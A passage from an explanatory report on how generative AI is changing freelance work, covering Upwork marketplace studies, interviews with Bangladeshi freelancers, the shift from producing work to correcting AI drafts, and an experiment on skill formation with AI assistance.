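Established freelancers may have lost income even though the totals held steady, because many newcomers joined. For example, if newcomers went from winning 100 of every 1,000 contracts to 300, established freelancers would have lost 22% of their contracts with no change in the total.

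The two versions also seem to disagree about which jobs freelancers moved toward. In the earlier one, established freelancers facing more competition, in fields such as software and data analytics, bid on proportionally fewer jobs worth over $1,000. Both results could be right. For example, if large jobs fell from 30% to 28% of exposed freelancers' bids and from 30% to 22% of other freelancers' bids, the exposed group would have moved upmarket relative to the others, even though both groups bid on proportionally fewer large jobs. Bids also don't show whether freelancers won the better-paid contracts.

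The slides *Strategic Responses to Technological Change* (2024) report that freelancers' bids became more concentrated by field after ChatGPT's launch. The index of specialisation adds up the squared shares of a freelancer's bids in each field. Someone who splits their bids equally between blog posts and translation scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and someone who splits them 80 to 20 scores 0.68. Experienced freelancers changed less and were more likely to take up AI within their existing field.

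Work in fields exposed to AI has disappeared faster than freelancers have left them. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) estimates that job posts in these markets fell by 22.1% and bids by 16.8%, which leaves about 7% more bids for each remaining job.

### Experience counts for less

Freelancers who stay in an exposed field may find that a strong profile wins them less work than it used to. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's launch, contracts per freelancer in translation, the most exposed category, fell by 7.0% relative to a category with no exposure. Over the last four quarters, the relative fall was 9.6%.

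They then built a model that predicts each person's contracts from four parts of their profile: self-description, education and past jobs, reputation on Upwork, and hourly rate. They divided the prediction among these parts using Shapley values, which average what each part adds over every order in which the parts could enter the model.

Suppose the model predicts 2 contracts for every writer without any information about them. Including a writer's reputation raises the prediction to 4, including only their hourly rate raises it to 3, and including both raises it to 4.5. Reputation adds 2 if it is included first and 1.5 if it is included second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.75. The hourly rate's Shapley value is 0.75, and the two values add up to the full increase of 2.5.

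In the work most exposed to AI, the combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% of predicted demand, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. The fall was almost inevitable, because the contributions must add up to a total that was itself falling. The rise for price is more informative, but it could mean either that clients wanted cheaper freelancers or that they took a high rate as a sign of quality.

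Siddiq and Zhang compared freelancers by hourly rate. Those who charged more had previously won more contracts. In the last four quarters of the study, this lead in contracts shrank by 7.9% more in the work most exposed to AI than in unexposed work, so demand had moved toward freelancers who charged less. Over the whole period since ChatGPT's launch, the estimate was 3.2% and not statistically significant.

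The lead of freelancers with strong profiles also shrank, by 10.3% in the last four quarters, but this result is less convincing. The study uses the log(x + 1) formula, and freelancers had no contracts in 52% of the quarters. So, as with Hui and colleagues' highly rated writers, the busiest freelancers could appear to lose their advantage even if clients valued them as much as before.

The sample also leaves out anyone who had closed their account by March 2026, so it probably understates the losses. Because the study counts contracts, a writer who kept every client by halving their rate would show no loss.

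Programmers seem to have done better on pay. According to Upwork figures cited in Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025), freelancers who needed coding for at least a quarter of their work earned 11% more for the same jobs than in November 2022. The figure isn't adjusted for inflation, which probably accounts for much of the increase.

### Why freelancers use tools that lower their prices

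Of the 30 Bangladeshi freelancers Hasan interviewed, 21 used AI in their own work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 did both. Eleven of the 16 thought it was replacing someone or something other than themselves, such as beginners, basic tasks or people in other trades.

Hasan calls the freelancers' situation an "adoption bind". Each freelancer uses AI to stay competitive, but the going price falls when competitors and clients have the same tools. One participant said his community had an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than $5, but people were now selling them for $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then design templates and AI.

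A hypothetical example shows why the bind is hard to escape. A designer needs five hours to make a logo by hand and one hour with AI. A logo sells for $50 while other designers work by hand, but for $12 once they all use AI. The table shows the designer's hourly earnings in each case.

| | Others work by hand | Others use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Designer works by hand | $10.00 | $2.40 |
| Designer uses AI | $50.00 | $12.00 |

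A designer earns more by using AI, whatever other designers do. But once everyone has adopted it, a designer with four orders a week earns $48 instead of $200. Earning $200 again would take about 17 orders a week, which designers as a group can expect only if the price elasticity of demand is at least 1. A price floor would protect them all, but any newcomer can undercut it.

Clients may also pay less because they know a freelancer used AI. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues in which people reduced the pay of workers who used AI even when the quality was the same. Freelancers therefore have a reason to hide that they use AI.

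Hasan's sample of 30 was too small to show how common these experiences are, and it was not random. He recruited participants through personal networks, referrals and Facebook groups, and 25 were students. All had active profiles, so the sample missed people who had already given up freelancing. Even with random selection, the 95% interval for the share who saw AI replacing work would run from about 36% to 70%. Only three participants described price pressure directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices.

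#### Freelancers in lower-income countries

Hasan did not measure earnings, and the marketplace data provide only isolated results. For example, Qiao and colleagues found larger gains for American web developers, and Zhu found losses among Kenyan essay writers, but neither result shows a trend in earnings for a country that exports digital services.

AI may also help freelancers in these countries enter new markets. Wharton reports that the number of people bidding for software and data work rose most among international freelancers, who may have used AI to overcome language barriers or a lack of formal training. If clients are also turning to cheaper freelancers, people in low-wage countries could win work from those in richer ones. They would still face more competition from each other, and many of them do the basic tasks that AI does best.

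### From producing to checking

Freelancers who keep their clients may end up doing different work for them. Rajpal argues that clients increasingly produce a first draft with AI and then hire someone to correct it, for less than they used to pay for original work. Freelancers learn mainly through paid jobs, so a writer who mostly corrects AI drafts gets less practice at writing. As AI improves, it takes over the corrections too, and the writer has lost the old skill without learning a new one.

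Translators faced automation earlier. As machine translation improved, many moved from writing translations to correcting them at lower rates, although correcting a fluent but wrong sentence can take more care than translating it from scratch. Rajpal's account of other freelancers relies partly on interviews from a study that is still in progress.

Some of the work of correcting AI does take skill, however. A developer in Hasan's interviews said that clients often build 60% to 70% of a software project with AI and then get stuck, and that finishing it takes a fairly senior developer. Such a job could pay well and teach the developer a lot, much more than a beginner would learn from being hired to fix the commas in product descriptions.

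#### An experiment on learning with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. They asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o chatbot capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

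According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill people most need to check AI's code. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, but this difference could be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

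| How participants used AI | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix errors repeatedly | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 minutes | 86% |

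The last row suggests that people can learn from code they did not write, if they take the time to understand it. But participants chose their own approach, and with 26 people spread over six patterns, a few strong programmers could account for a high average.

The trial supports one part of Rajpal's argument, that people learn less from a task when AI does it for them. It didn't test whether experienced workers lose skills they already have, which would require following them for months or years. Participants also used a chatbot rather than a coding agent. The researchers told them to work as fast as they could, which discourages learning, but freelancers paid a fixed price also have an incentive to work fast.

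Evidence from ordinary practice is weaker. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer groups of programmers practise differently from earlier ones in a way that fits the use of AI, but it doesn't establish that AI is the cause. Shen and Tamkin cite a writing experiment by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's emails and Facebook posts. The improvement did not carry over to later tasks people did alone, which shows a failure to learn rather than a loss of skill.

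Freelancers also use AI to teach themselves, as *Upskilling with Generative AI* (Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes. Rajpal, a co-author, writes that they use it to plan their learning and explore unfamiliar skills, but don't trust it as their main teacher. They mostly learn what they need to stay employable, without the mentors and paid training that employees may have.

### How clients and workers share the gains

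In the hypothetical market from earlier, freelancers sell 100 websites a month at $1,000 each, and AI halves the hours and the price per site. The clients' gain in this table includes the benefit to new buyers, who value a site at $500 to $1,000.

| Price elasticity | Clients' monthly gain | Change in freelancers' total income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $58,600 | −$29,300 |
| 1 | $69,300 | $0 |
| 1.5 | $82,800 | +$41,400 |

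Clients gain at least $50,000 in every case, because they save $500 on each site they would have bought anyway. Freelancers gain only if demand is elastic. The gains would be split more evenly if freelancers could keep their prices up, but the shift toward cheaper freelancers on Upwork suggests that doing so is getting harder in fields exposed to AI.

A plumber who builds their own website for $425 in time and subscription fees, instead of spending $660 to hire and brief a freelancer, saves $235. The freelancer loses a $500 order but has five hours free for other work, so the size of the loss depends on how quickly they find another client.

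#### New paid work

Jobs that involve AI have replaced some of the lost work. Chin and colleagues found that Upwork posts for these jobs shifted between 2023 and 2025 toward video production, marketing automation and connecting AI models to other software, and away from writing with AI. Pairs of tasks that clients rarely requested together before generative AI made up 8.4% of the pairs in AI-related posts, compared with 2.4% in other posts.

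The gains from new AI-related work are still much smaller than the losses elsewhere. Upwork's figures for the third quarter of 2026 imply that annual spending on AI-related work rose by about $60 million in a year, while spending on everything else fell by roughly $175 million to $210 million. The growth therefore offset about a third of the decline, not all of which was due to AI.

AI-related work also tends to go to different people. Huxiu reports that nearly half of the AI-related job posts in IT and networking specify expert-level experience. A beginner who would once have started by making simple banners can't easily switch to connecting an AI model to a company's booking system.

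Upwork (2026) reports that freelancers doing AI work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't use AI. That comparison spans different fields, and Chin and colleagues found almost no gap in posted rates within the same field and month. Upwork also reports that contracts for experts using AI in an established profession grew by 72% in a year, with earnings up 22%. The company has an interest in such results, and it doesn't say how large this category was initially.

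#### Measured and reported effects

Some groups' gains and losses appear in market data or experiments, while others are known only from what people say.

| Group | Measured | Only reported |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance writers and translators | Fewer jobs and lower earnings on marketplaces | Lower pay for correcting AI drafts |
| Freelance web developers | More jobs for established developers in 2023, in one study; fewer posts in 2026 | More requests to finish what AI started |
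| Self-published novelists | Lower revenue per book in most genres | |
| Illustrators and designers | Fewer posts for image work; fewer human-made stock images | Falling prices for logos |
| Bangladeshi freelancers | | Faster work, lower prices and the loss of basic tasks |
| Beginners | Fewer entry-level posts; fewer young employees in exposed jobs | Fewer chances to learn |
| Small clients | Faster drafting in experiments | Money saved by not hiring |

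Losses that workers report may be as real as measured ones, but their cause is harder to establish. An illustrator whose client stops sending work rarely learns whether the client switched to AI, found someone cheaper or ran out of money. People who have lost work may also be more willing to answer a survey about AI, and those who have left the trade are hard to reach.

Upwork surveyed 2,400 skilled US workers in March and April 2026 and found that 38% were freelancing, up from 28% a year earlier. The company takes this as a sign that people want more control over their careers, but some may be freelancing because they could not find a job.
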